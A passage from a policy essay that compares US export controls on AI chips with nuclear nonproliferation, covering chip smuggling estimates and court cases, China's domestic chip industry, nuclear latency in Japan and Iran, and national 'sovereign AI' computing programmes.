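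The official reasons for raising a limit would also help show whether the government had lost control of the technology. In 1999 it raised the limit to allow exports of computers that it admitted had military uses, because it thought it could no longer control them. BIS's decision in January 2026 to consider sales of H200-class chips to China is a step in the same direction, though it may reflect a commercial choice more than a loss of control. Licence figures could help to distinguish the two. The limit of 85,000 MTOPS had little practical effect in 2001, when exporters applied for only 16 licences for computers at or above it and the government approved 15.

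A third sign would be dangerous models that can be trained with less computing power than the rules allow. A data centre can rent about 750 H100s to Chinese companies without triggering the 2026 rule. Those chips would take about 11 years to perform 10^26 operations. But if the computing power needed to train a given model keeps halving every eight months, in about four years the same chips could train an equally capable model in two months.

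Developers might also learn to train leading models across many small sites linked by ordinary internet connections. That would be the closest equivalent to the clusters of the 1990s, because each site could be too small for satellites to detect. BIS's rule would still count the sites' combined computing power, but officials would first have to discover that the sites were working together.

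## Smuggling and home production under denial

Export limits also fail if the denied country smuggles in the restricted goods or learns to make them. Critics argue that denial creates the rival it was meant to prevent, because a country that cannot buy a technology will spend almost anything to develop it at home, a process called indigenization. Defenders answer that a country forced to work alone takes years longer to succeed and spends more.

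Both claims can be true, since denial may delay a country and still leave it more independent than it would otherwise have been. Testing them requires estimates of what the country would have built anyway, how much later it succeeded and what it paid. The first is hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the supplier had kept selling.

### Nuclear programmes after denial

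| Country | What it lost | What it then achieved | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | American bomb research, August 1946 | First nuclear test, October 1952 | 6 years |
| China | Soviet nuclear help, 1959 to 1960 | First nuclear test, October 1964 | 4 to 5 years |
| India | Canadian help with reactors, May 1974 | First power reactor built without foreign help, July 1983 | 9 years |
| Pakistan | A French reprocessing plant, 1978 | Enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, mid-1980s | About 7 years |
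| India | The American supercomputer it wanted, 1987 | PARAM 8000 supercomputer, 1991 | 4 years |

These intervals exaggerate the delay, since each project would have taken years even with foreign help.

British scientists had helped to design the first American bombs and expected to share in the results, but the McMahon Act of 1946 made it a crime to give nuclear weapons information to any other country. Clement Attlee's government had already approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, so the Act did not prompt Britain's nuclear ambitions. It probably delayed them by a couple of years at most, because William Penney, who led the British design, had worked at Los Alamos and remembered a great deal. The project still cost about £100 million, which Attlee's government spent without telling Parliament what the money was for.

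The best evidence for the critics comes from 1949, when the American and British governments discussed a plan under which Britain would receive American-made bombs and limit its own production. Reliable access might therefore have kept the British programme small, but the talks collapsed after Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on its programme who had spied for the Soviet Union. The United States resumed cooperation in 1958, eight months after Britain exploded its own powerful hydrogen bomb. India likewise regained access by succeeding without it, when the nuclear suppliers exempted it from their rules in 2008. Other denied governments could reasonably conclude that they should persist.

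China's leaders decided to build a bomb in 1955. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised them a sample weapon, but it withdrew the offer in June 1959 and brought its experts home the following summer. That was too late to stop the programme, because the Soviet Union had already supplied the hardest part, much of the equipment for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou. In December 1960 US intelligence thought China would most likely test a bomb in 1963. China tested one in October 1964, only about a year later than that, though it had funded the programme during a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

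India's power programme suffered more than its weapons programme. Canada withdrew after India's 1974 test, leaving a reactor in Rajasthan half finished. India brought it into service in 1981, more than seven years after its twin. The reactors needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and lets a reactor run on natural uranium. India's heavy-water plants were late and unreliable, and an explosion closed one in 1977. India also bought heavy water on the black market. In 1983 a West German trader, Alfred Hempel, diverted 15 tonnes of Norwegian heavy water to Bombay.

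India planned to have 2,700 megawatts of nuclear power by 1980 but had only about 600 by then, and it did not reach the target until around 2000. Denial cannot explain all of the delay, because the target was optimistic and money was short. By the late 1990s India was making enough heavy water to export some. The research reactor that Canada supplied kept making plutonium, and India finished a larger one in 1985. The reactors India built alone were outside IAEA safeguards, so the suppliers lost inspectors' access as well as sales.

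### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts. By then, the country had been seeking a bomb for almost four years.

Khan's buyers ordered components instead of whole centrifuges because export lists covered few components. They bought steel tubes in the Netherlands and electrical inverters, which control a centrifuge's speed, in Britain. Britain restricted the inverters after a member of Parliament asked about them in 1978, but Pakistan had already received some. China also reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons.

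Pakistan's centrifuge project was already under way when France withdrew from the reprocessing plant, but the withdrawal left Pakistan more dependent on Khan. The withdrawal probably also delayed Pakistan's production of plutonium for weapons, which began only around the time of its 1998 tests.

Pakistan had created the network to evade export controls. The most harmful consequence came later, when Khan and his partners used it to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

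A. Q. Khan sold designs and machines for making bomb material, so a customer could continue without him. Chip smugglers are less dangerous in this respect, because selling finished chips does not teach the buyer how to make them. The buyer has to come back when the chips are out of date.

### A supercomputer from ordinary parts

In the 1980s India asked to buy a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting. The United States feared India would use the machine for weapons research, so it refused to sell the model India wanted and offered a less powerful one, which India bought. In 1988 the Indian government also founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and gave it three years to build an Indian supercomputer.

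The centre unveiled PARAM 8000 in 1991. It linked 64 freely available British-made processors and could in theory perform about a billion calculations per second, more than the Cray that the United States had refused to sell. Real programs ran much slower because they had to divide their work among the processors. PARAM was an early example of the clusters that later undermined the American limits on supercomputers.

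Of the five cases, this one supports the critics most clearly, because India might well not have set up the centre if it could have bought the machine it wanted. But India designed only the computer, not its processors. A country that cannot obtain AI chips has to make the processors too, which is far harder.

### How many chips reach China

Selling American AI chips is legal inside China even if the seller obtained them in breach of US law, so brokers advertise openly. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Sellers may exaggerate, and two brokers can advertise the same chips. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China during 2024, but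 thought the number could be from 20,000 to 800,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated chip smuggling into China using evidence from both the export side and the Chinese side. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists described as diverted or missing, which came to the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s. It then allowed for false allegations and assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers by how much each sold, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate was that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power.

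Even the low estimate is nearly six times the cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for a country such as Portugal or Mexico. If that estimate is right, China obtained far more restricted computing power illegally than the rule would have let most countries import under the cap.

The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI took its figures for sales per broker largely from CNAS. An estimate of 452,000 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, also started from CNAS's work. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. Two cases account for nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch AI's tally of allegations.

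### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

In the larger of the two cases, prosecutors say three men connected with Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer, conspired to send servers to China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, a company in Southeast Asia bought servers worth about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. To deceive inspectors, the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers.

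One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. The third man is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant, and The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* notes that the company has cut ties with all three.

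An earlier case shows why the dollar value of a smuggling scheme is a poor guide to how many chips arrived. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan, admitted trying to export H100 and H200 chips worth $160 million, some of them labelled as adapters. Prosecutors called it the first conviction for diverting AI chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). They also said they had stopped about $100 million worth of the chips from leaving the US, and Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China.

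The second large case in Epoch AI's tally is the least certain. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but nobody has proved that, and Megaspeed says it has obeyed US export law.

American investigators began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Commerce Department did not put the company on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. It also blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which denied diverting restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Investigators may need a long time to gather evidence, but the delay gives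 smugglers time to finish their business.

Chip smuggling appears to have grown in response to the controls. Gregory Allen, a researcher at CSIS, told Congress in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023. By mid-2024, journalists had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which claimed to have completed a deal worth more than $100 million.

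### What the November rule adds

The remote-access rule deals with physical diversion and with rented chips, which Epoch AI's smuggling figures leave out. The licences for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries are meant to stop diversion. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that they also cover transfers within each country, so a company in Malaysia needs a licence to pass chips to a Malaysian buyer. This matters because smugglers often resell chips several times before exporting them.

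BIS can also tell an individual company that a shipment poses an unacceptable risk of diversion and so needs a licence, according to National Law Review. Malaysia's trade minister said data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA (2026) reports. Electricity use is worth checking because dummy servers that fool a visiting inspector use no power. If the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites were running, they would need at least 50 megawatts.

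### What China makes for itself

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 7 million chips of its two latest generations by October 2025, according to Epoch AI. Kessler's figure may have been too low. Huawei's reported 2025 revenue of $7.5 billion from AI processors would work out to $37,500 per chip if it sold only 200,000, which is high unless the revenue includes complete servers.

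Huawei was aiming to make about 750,000 of a newer chip, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei has said that this chip performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as an H100. Meeting the target would add the equivalent of about 380,000 H100s, somewhat less than Epoch AI's central estimate of what smugglers brought in during 2025.

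Manufacturing is one constraint. SMIC, which makes the 950PR, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it has to expose some layers of a chip several times with older ones. Each extra step costs money and can introduce defects. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is *e*^(−*AD*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. If defects double from 0.1 to 0.2 per square centimetre, the share of defect-free chips falls from 90 to 82 per cent for a phone chip of 1 square centimetre, and from 45 to 20 per cent for an AI chip of 8 square centimetres. A factory that does well with phone chips can therefore struggle with AI processors, though these defect rates are illustrative and makers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts.

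Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer working chips than TSMC from each wafer (the silicon disc on which factories make chips). SMIC plans to expand its most advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies it started from about 20,000. A wafer has room for about 65 chips of 8 square centimetres. Even if only 20 per cent worked, making 750,000 processors a year would take fewer than 5,000 wafers a month. SMIC also has to make phone chips on its advanced lines, but a lack of wafers is probably not the only limit on processor production.

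Memory may be the tighter limit on China's production of AI chips. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips beside the processor to supply data quickly. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes this memory in volume, although Huawei is shipping products that contain its own version. Huawei has not said where the memory comes from. If it depends on old stocks or smuggled parts, output could fall when these run out.

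Some of Huawei's earlier chips were not made entirely in China either. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a customer after a processor it had made for that customer was found in a Huawei Ascend chip. Production figures can therefore overstate what Chinese factories can do on their own.

Chinese chips are also less attractive to developers because of their software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes this software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. They can still train on Chinese chips, but at a higher cost.

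### Did the controls create China's chip industry?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'*, an Indonesian-language report, quotes him as saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent and that the controls had given Chinese companies energy and government support. He has since put that share at zero, according to Tom's Hardware. Huang had an obvious interest in the argument, and market share does not measure China's computing power, since a country could buy every chip from its own makers and still have too few.

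Beijing was also paying for a chip industry long before the 2022 controls. It set up a national investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan led to a target that by 2025 China would make 70 per cent of the chips it used. A second, larger fund followed in 2019, when the United States was already restricting sales to Huawei.

China has refused some American chips as well. In July 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, but Beijing then restricted imports of it. American officials also approved sales of the stronger H200 under the January 2026 rule, but deliveries were held up. Finance.ua's Russian-language report *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* attributes the delay to customs disputes and American demands to monitor how buyers used the chips, and adds that Chinese authorities were advising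 companies to buy domestic ones. Chinese policy therefore accounts for some of Huawei's orders, although Beijing might have been less eager to favour Huawei if American supply had been dependable.

Chinese developers seem to want more chips than they can get. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A developer that is behind has a reason to blame a shortage, but the prices buyers pay support his claim. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips could cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Companies probably wouldn't pay that much, and risk losing Nvidia's technical support, if Huawei's chips served them equally well.

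The controls thus seem to have sped up the growth of China's chip industry rather than started it. Customers that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia turned to Huawei, but the controls also made it much harder for Huawei to supply them.

### How long a delay

Most published comparisons measure how far China is behind, not how far the controls have set it back. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that China's best models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The controls could have set China back by less than that if it would have been behind without them, or by more if it would have been ahead.

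Huawei's processors give a rough estimate of the delay that denial caused in hardware. In August 2019, when TSMC still made its chips, Huawei announced an Ascend processor capable of 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That was twice the speed of Nvidia's best chip, and Nvidia did not announce a faster one until the following May. By 2025 Huawei's best was the Ascend 910C, which came close to the H100 about two and a half years after Nvidia began selling it. By this comparison, losing access to foreign factories and equipment set Huawei back two to three years. Much of that delay came from the rule that cut it off from TSMC in 2020, before the wider controls began.

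The delay to AI developers is shorter, because they could stockpile chips, smuggle them or rent them abroad. If the computing power used for leading models quadruples every year, about the pace Epoch AI found up to 2024, a developer with half its rival's computing power reaches any given level six months later, and one with a quarter reaches it a year later. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. Smuggling the equivalent of another 660,000 would have shortened the delay by about four months, or between two and seven months across the range of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling. This assumes that the leading developers got the smuggled chips, but some went to small buyers who ordered a few hundred at a time.

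On the best available figures, Huawei's chips are therefore two to three years behind, and Chinese AI models are probably some months behind. Whether that counts as success depends on how governments use the time. Project Glasswing suggests that a few months can help defenders who fix their software quickly, but not those who take a year to update it. A lead is also less useful if the United States uses it only to build stronger models, because Chinese chipmakers are using the same months to win customers and improve their products. The United States withheld its bomb research from Britain, an ally, for 12 years, and Britain was repeating the work for much of that time before the United States shared it.

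## Nuclear latency and national AI computing capacity

Britain, China and Pakistan built nuclear weapons. Other governments have built plants that can make bomb material and then stopped, which leaves them able to build a weapon later. The NPT has no separate class for these countries, so one that could make a bomb within months has the same legal status as one that has never owned a reactor.

A country has nuclear latency if it has the technical means to build a nuclear weapon but has not built one. If its government deliberately keeps those means in case conditions worsen, it is hedging. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite described hedging as a strategy of keeping, or seeming to keep, the option of building nuclear weapons within a few weeks to a few years. Bowen and Moran (2015), in *The implications of Iran's nuclear strategy*, quote his requirement that the option rest on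 "an indigenous technical capacity". By that definition, a country that would need a foreign supplier to finish a weapon is not hedging.

Nuclear latency is much more common than nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries had enrichment or reprocessing plants at some time between 1939 and 2012. Only ten countries, including South Africa, have ever built a nuclear weapon, so about two-thirds of those with plants never did. Fuhrmann explains in *Nuclear Latency Dataset* that the data cover 253 plants and include, for example, whether each had foreign help and whether the government may have built it in secret. A country with a plant could make the material for a weapon, but it may not be able to design a warhead or want one.

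### Japan's plutonium

Japan has been able to reprocess spent fuel since the 1970s. According to *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), it could probably develop nuclear weapons "within a matter of months". At the end of 2023, the Japanese government declared about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. Almost 9 tonnes were in Japan, more than 1,000 times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. This plutonium comes from power reactors, so it is less convenient for weapons, but a capable state could use it.

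It is hard to tell whether Japan is hedging, because a government that only wanted to reuse its spent fuel would have built much the same plants as Japan has. Levite used Japan as an example of hedging in 2002, but he and Dalton now find little public evidence that it has active plans for a weapons option.

Since 1967 Japanese governments have followed three principles: not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. On 14 October 2026 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that her government still upheld all three, but that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording in security documents due by the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), which relays a Japanese newspaper. The dispute is mainly about the third principle. UA.News' *Japan considers removing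 reference to non-nuclear principles from arms transfer rules* describes a proposal to let nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency. These would presumably be American, so the change would tie Japan more closely to the United States without bringing it nearer to building its own bomb.

Some other American allies are discussing latency more openly. Levite and Dalton report that many South Korean politicians explicitly call for it, that Poland's president wants a security strategy "based on nuclear potential", and that Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law in June 2026. Levite and Dalton link this interest to fear that the United States will withdraw its protection.

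### Iran after two wars

Iran halted a secret weapons programme in 2003 and has hedged since then, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026). By October 2023 it was able to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. It was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, although its only working nuclear power station, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent. On the assumptions used earlier for reactor fuel, enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 98 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

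Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and the United States joined in, striking the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The two countries again went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit nuclear sites. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

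The attacks also left inspectors unable to monitor Iran's enriched uranium. Before June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which Grossi says could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month, but since the first strikes they have visited only Bushehr, most recently in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They were due to see a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the 2025 war began, and the agency still does not know the plant's exact location. In November the agency reported that it could not rule out diversion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

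If the uranium survived, Iran would need only a small plant to finish enriching it. Material for one bomb would take about 126 more separative work units. A hidden plant with 200 advanced centrifuges, each doing five units a year, could do that work in under seven weeks, though nobody outside Iran has shown that such a plant exists. Iran would still have to build the weapon.

Iranian officials have set several conditions for letting inspectors back. In June 2026, after an interim deal with the United States, Grossi signalled that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could do so only after a final agreement, as ABC 10 News' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports. In mid-November a deputy foreign minister said the war would have to end permanently first, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged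 nuclear sites* (2026). Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that the head of Iran's nuclear programme said the IAEA could not demand access until it condemned the attacks. Iran has some reason to worry, since a report on what survived could help an enemy choose its next targets, but refusing inspections would also hide any attempt to build a bomb quickly.

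Pressure in Iran to leave the NPT has spread beyond parliament. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). The supreme leader has the final say. The week before, the head of the national security council had said that Iran had not decided to change its nuclear doctrine. Ali Shamkhani, a former head of that council, concluded from the 2025 war that Iran should have acquired nuclear weapons, according to INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute.

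If Iran left the treaty, inspectors would lose their legal basis for inspecting Bushehr, but little would change at the bombed sites, which they already cannot enter. Iran's threat to withdraw is therefore weaker than it was before Iran refused access.

Japan and Iran are both non-nuclear-weapon states with the same rights under Article IV of the treaty, yet other governments tolerate Japan's latency and two of them attacked Iran's. This is partly because of conduct, since Japan lets inspectors check its plutonium, while Iran has a record of secret work and enriched uranium far beyond its civilian needs. Washington's different treatment of Japan and South Korea suggests that American policy matters too. The nuclear regime is therefore also unequal in who may come close to a weapon, and it has no agreed criteria for deciding this.

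### Whether latency makes a country safer

Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark argued in 2017 that nuclear latency mainly brings risks, including pressure from governments that want to stop the country from building a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach, by contrast, found that countries with latency were less likely to be the target of a dispute. These results are compatible if, for example, other governments avoid border clashes with such a country but impose sanctions on it.

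Self-selection makes both results hard to interpret. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands have had enrichment or reprocessing plants as well as American protection, which alone might deter attackers. Iran and North Korea sought nuclear technology partly because they already had powerful enemies.

In his 2024 book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann sets out three ways in which latency could deter an attack, as *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* summarises them:

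- The country threatens to build a bomb if attacked.
- It threatens to build one and use it against the attacker later.
- The attacker cannot be sure that the country does not already have one.

He expects deterrence to work if the country can make fissile material, has a lot at stake, and has no programme unambiguously meant for weapons.

Tristan Volpe studies how governments bargain for concessions by offering to stay unarmed. Other countries must believe both a government's threat to build a bomb and its promise to stop if it gets what it wants. A country with one research reactor can easily promise to stop, but its threat is not believable. When a country is weeks from a bomb, others believe the threat but doubt that it will stop. Volpe thinks bargaining works best in between, when a country can make fissile material but has not gone much further.

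*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* examines how Iran tried to use its ability to build nuclear weapons between October 2023 and January 2025. Early in the Gaza war, Iran expanded its ability to make weapons-grade uranium, and its officials praised the power this gave them. At first this seems to have helped discourage a stronger American response to attacks by Iran's allies. During 2024 Israel weakened those allies and exposed the limits of Iran's missiles. Iran's leaders apparently came to fear that boasting about the programme would invite an attack. They tried to lower tensions while quietly advancing work on weapons, but Israel and the United States still attacked.

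The article concludes that Fuhrmann's three conditions were arguably all present and that deterrence still failed. The third condition is doubtful, however, because a country leaves little ambiguity when it enriches to 60 per cent with no reactor that needs it and its officials talk about building a bomb. Volpe's account fits better, since Iran could easily make its threat believable but could not reassure its enemies. The evidence is one case, pieced together from public statements and actions, and Iran's other defences were failing at the same time. Still, the case suggests that latency is safest for the countries that need it least, such as Japan.

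### What a country owns when it owns "sovereign AI"

Many governments now want "sovereign AI". *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines it as the ability to govern important AI systems under national law while keeping enough control over data, computing power, models and safety. It ranges from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign companies. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) gives export controls and sanctions as reasons for seeking it, because they showed that access could be cut off from abroad. Nuclear hedgers have much the same motive, since they also want to insure against a worse future.

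How much protection national computing capacity gives a country depends on which parts of the system it controls. If a data centre stands on its territory, its courts and police have authority over the building. If local companies own the chips, they can keep using them after the supplier stops selling. The data centre's operator decides who may log in and can lock a customer out within minutes. Holding a model's weights protects a country from losing access to the model overnight, which happened to the EU's cybersecurity agency with Anthropic's models.

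Control of AI computing capacity differs across three large programmes. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a 20 billion euro fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. India's government approved a mission worth about $1.25 billion in March 2024, and by late 2025 it had arranged for about 38,000 chips that researchers and start-ups could rent at subsidised prices. In May 2025 the UAE announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of electricity, enough for about 5 million H100s. The campus's first large cluster is to use 1 gigawatt.

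| | EU gigafactories | India's AI mission | UAE campus, first cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | European partnerships of companies and governments | Private data-centre companies in India | G42, an Emirati company |
| Chips | Probably American designs | Mostly American designs | American designs |
| Operator | European partnerships | Private cloud companies | OpenAI and Oracle, both American |
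| Models | Whatever European users train or run | Includes new models by Indian developers | Mainly OpenAI's, though the UAE also develops its own |

The UAE's campus is by far the largest and the least independent, since American companies would operate the first cluster. All the chips in India's programme would have fitted under the Diffusion Rule's cap for one country if they were no more powerful than H100s. A gigafactory in Poland would have needed at least twice Poland's cap, unless BIS had approved its operator separately.

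Most countries have much less. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a worldwide census of the AI chips that public cloud companies rent out. The census sorts countries into a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. It leaves out government supercomputers and companies' private clusters, so it may understate what some countries have. It may also overstate countries' control over the chips, because it counts a data centre towards the country where it stands even if a foreign company owns everything inside.

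### Where the comparison with hedging fails

A nuclear hedger can build a weapon without foreign help. Japan, for example, already has the plutonium, plants and engineers, and the plutonium will still be usable in decades. None of the three AI programmes could replace its chips without foreign suppliers, so none is a hedge by Levite's definition. Chinese chips would give a country a second supplier but would not make it self-sufficient.

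A country that lost its supplier of AI chips would fall behind gradually. Suppose its chips matched those of a leading developer today and the leader's computing power quadrupled every year. After three years the country would have a sixty-fourth of the leader's computing power. It could still train better models than before, because methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every eight months, the same chips could by then train a model that would need about 23 times as much computing power today. That might be plenty for keeping hospitals and banks running, but it would be far too little to match the leader, and the chips would gradually break.

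The other large difference is that a data centre is useful as soon as it opens, whereas a latent bomb does nothing until someone builds it. An Indian start-up that rents chips to build a translation service is using the country's AI capacity for its ordinary purpose. This makes the capacity easier to justify than a uranium plant that no reactor needs. It also means that rivals have no single threshold to watch for, as they do with uranium enrichment beyond 20 per cent.

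Nuclear latency and computing capacity also support different kinds of threats. Iran could try to deter an attack by threatening to build a bomb, but a threat to train a large language model would deter nobody. A country with many chips can more plausibly bargain as a customer, by threatening to buy from another supplier. If talks fail, it risks losing its supply, but its programme is unlikely to provoke an air strike. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage of projects that come close to a monopoly on advanced AI, though India, with 38,000 chips, is far from having one.

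A closer nuclear parallel is a country that makes its own reactor fuel because it distrusts foreign suppliers. Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States has banned imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, reports that countries are considering building their own enrichment plants as a hedge against shortages, and it argues that latency is not necessarily proliferation. Sovereign AI has a similar purpose but gives weaker protection. An enrichment plant removes the need to import enriched uranium, whereas a data centre full of imported chips removes the need for foreign computing services but leaves the country dependent on foreign hardware.

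### Telling a hedge from industrial policy

Governments also build data centres to create jobs, attract investors and help local companies. Levite and Dalton say that a state on the threshold of a bomb has the intention to get that far, a programme for doing it, a plan to convert its capacity quickly into weapons, and an idea of how to use its position for political gain. Outsiders cannot observe the intention, but they can look for signs of the other three.

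| Sign of a hedge | Nuclear version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity beyond civilian need | Uranium enriched to 60 per cent with no reactor to use it | Working chips left idle, or a large store of spares |
| A plan to convert quickly | Work on warhead parts before any decision to build | Legal power to take over private clusters, with rehearsals |
| Paying extra for independence | Making fuel at home when imports are cheaper | Training a national model when a better foreign one costs less |
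| Use as leverage | Threats to build a bomb if attacked | Threats to change suppliers unless the terms improve |

Unused capacity is the best of these signs for uranium but a poor one for chips. A power station needs a known amount of fuel, so surplus enrichment capacity is suspicious, while demand for computing power has no obvious limit and a government can nearly always find civilian users. Paying extra is ambiguous in both fields, because governments often support young industries they expect to become competitive later.

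A plan to convert civilian computing capacity for use in an emergency is stronger evidence of hedging. A government that only wants growth has little reason to practise running its hospitals' models without foreign software updates, or to reserve part of a private cluster for its army in an emergency. On the terms announced so far, India's subsidised rentals look like industrial policy, although its home-grown models would be a useful backup if a foreign company withdrew its own. The UAE seems unlikely to be hedging against the United States, since it plans to let American companies run the first cluster. The EU's insistence on European operators is closer to hedging, and the evidence would be much stronger if the EU also kept enough spare chips to run the gigafactories through an American embargo.

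## How excluded states organize

A country that distrusts its suppliers can build its own data centres or enrichment plants, but most countries cannot afford either. They can still act together: states without nuclear weapons have written a treaty that bans them for everyone, and developing countries have used the United Nations to ask for a share of AI.

### A nuclear treaty with one class of state

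The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, grew out of three conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people. Norway hosted the first in 2013, and Mexico and Austria hosted the others in 2014. Relief workers and scientists gave evidence, and the chair of the Norway conference concluded that probably no state or international body could cope with the immediate aftermath of a detonation. Countries without nuclear weapons had no part in talks about warhead numbers. This focus on harm to people gave them a stronger claim to be heard, because a war between other countries could spread fallout over them or ruin their harvests.

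After the Vienna conference in December 2014, Austria asked other governments to help close a gap in the law, since no treaty banned nuclear weapons for every state. The General Assembly voted in December 2016 to start negotiations, which all nine nuclear-armed states skipped. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the finished treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

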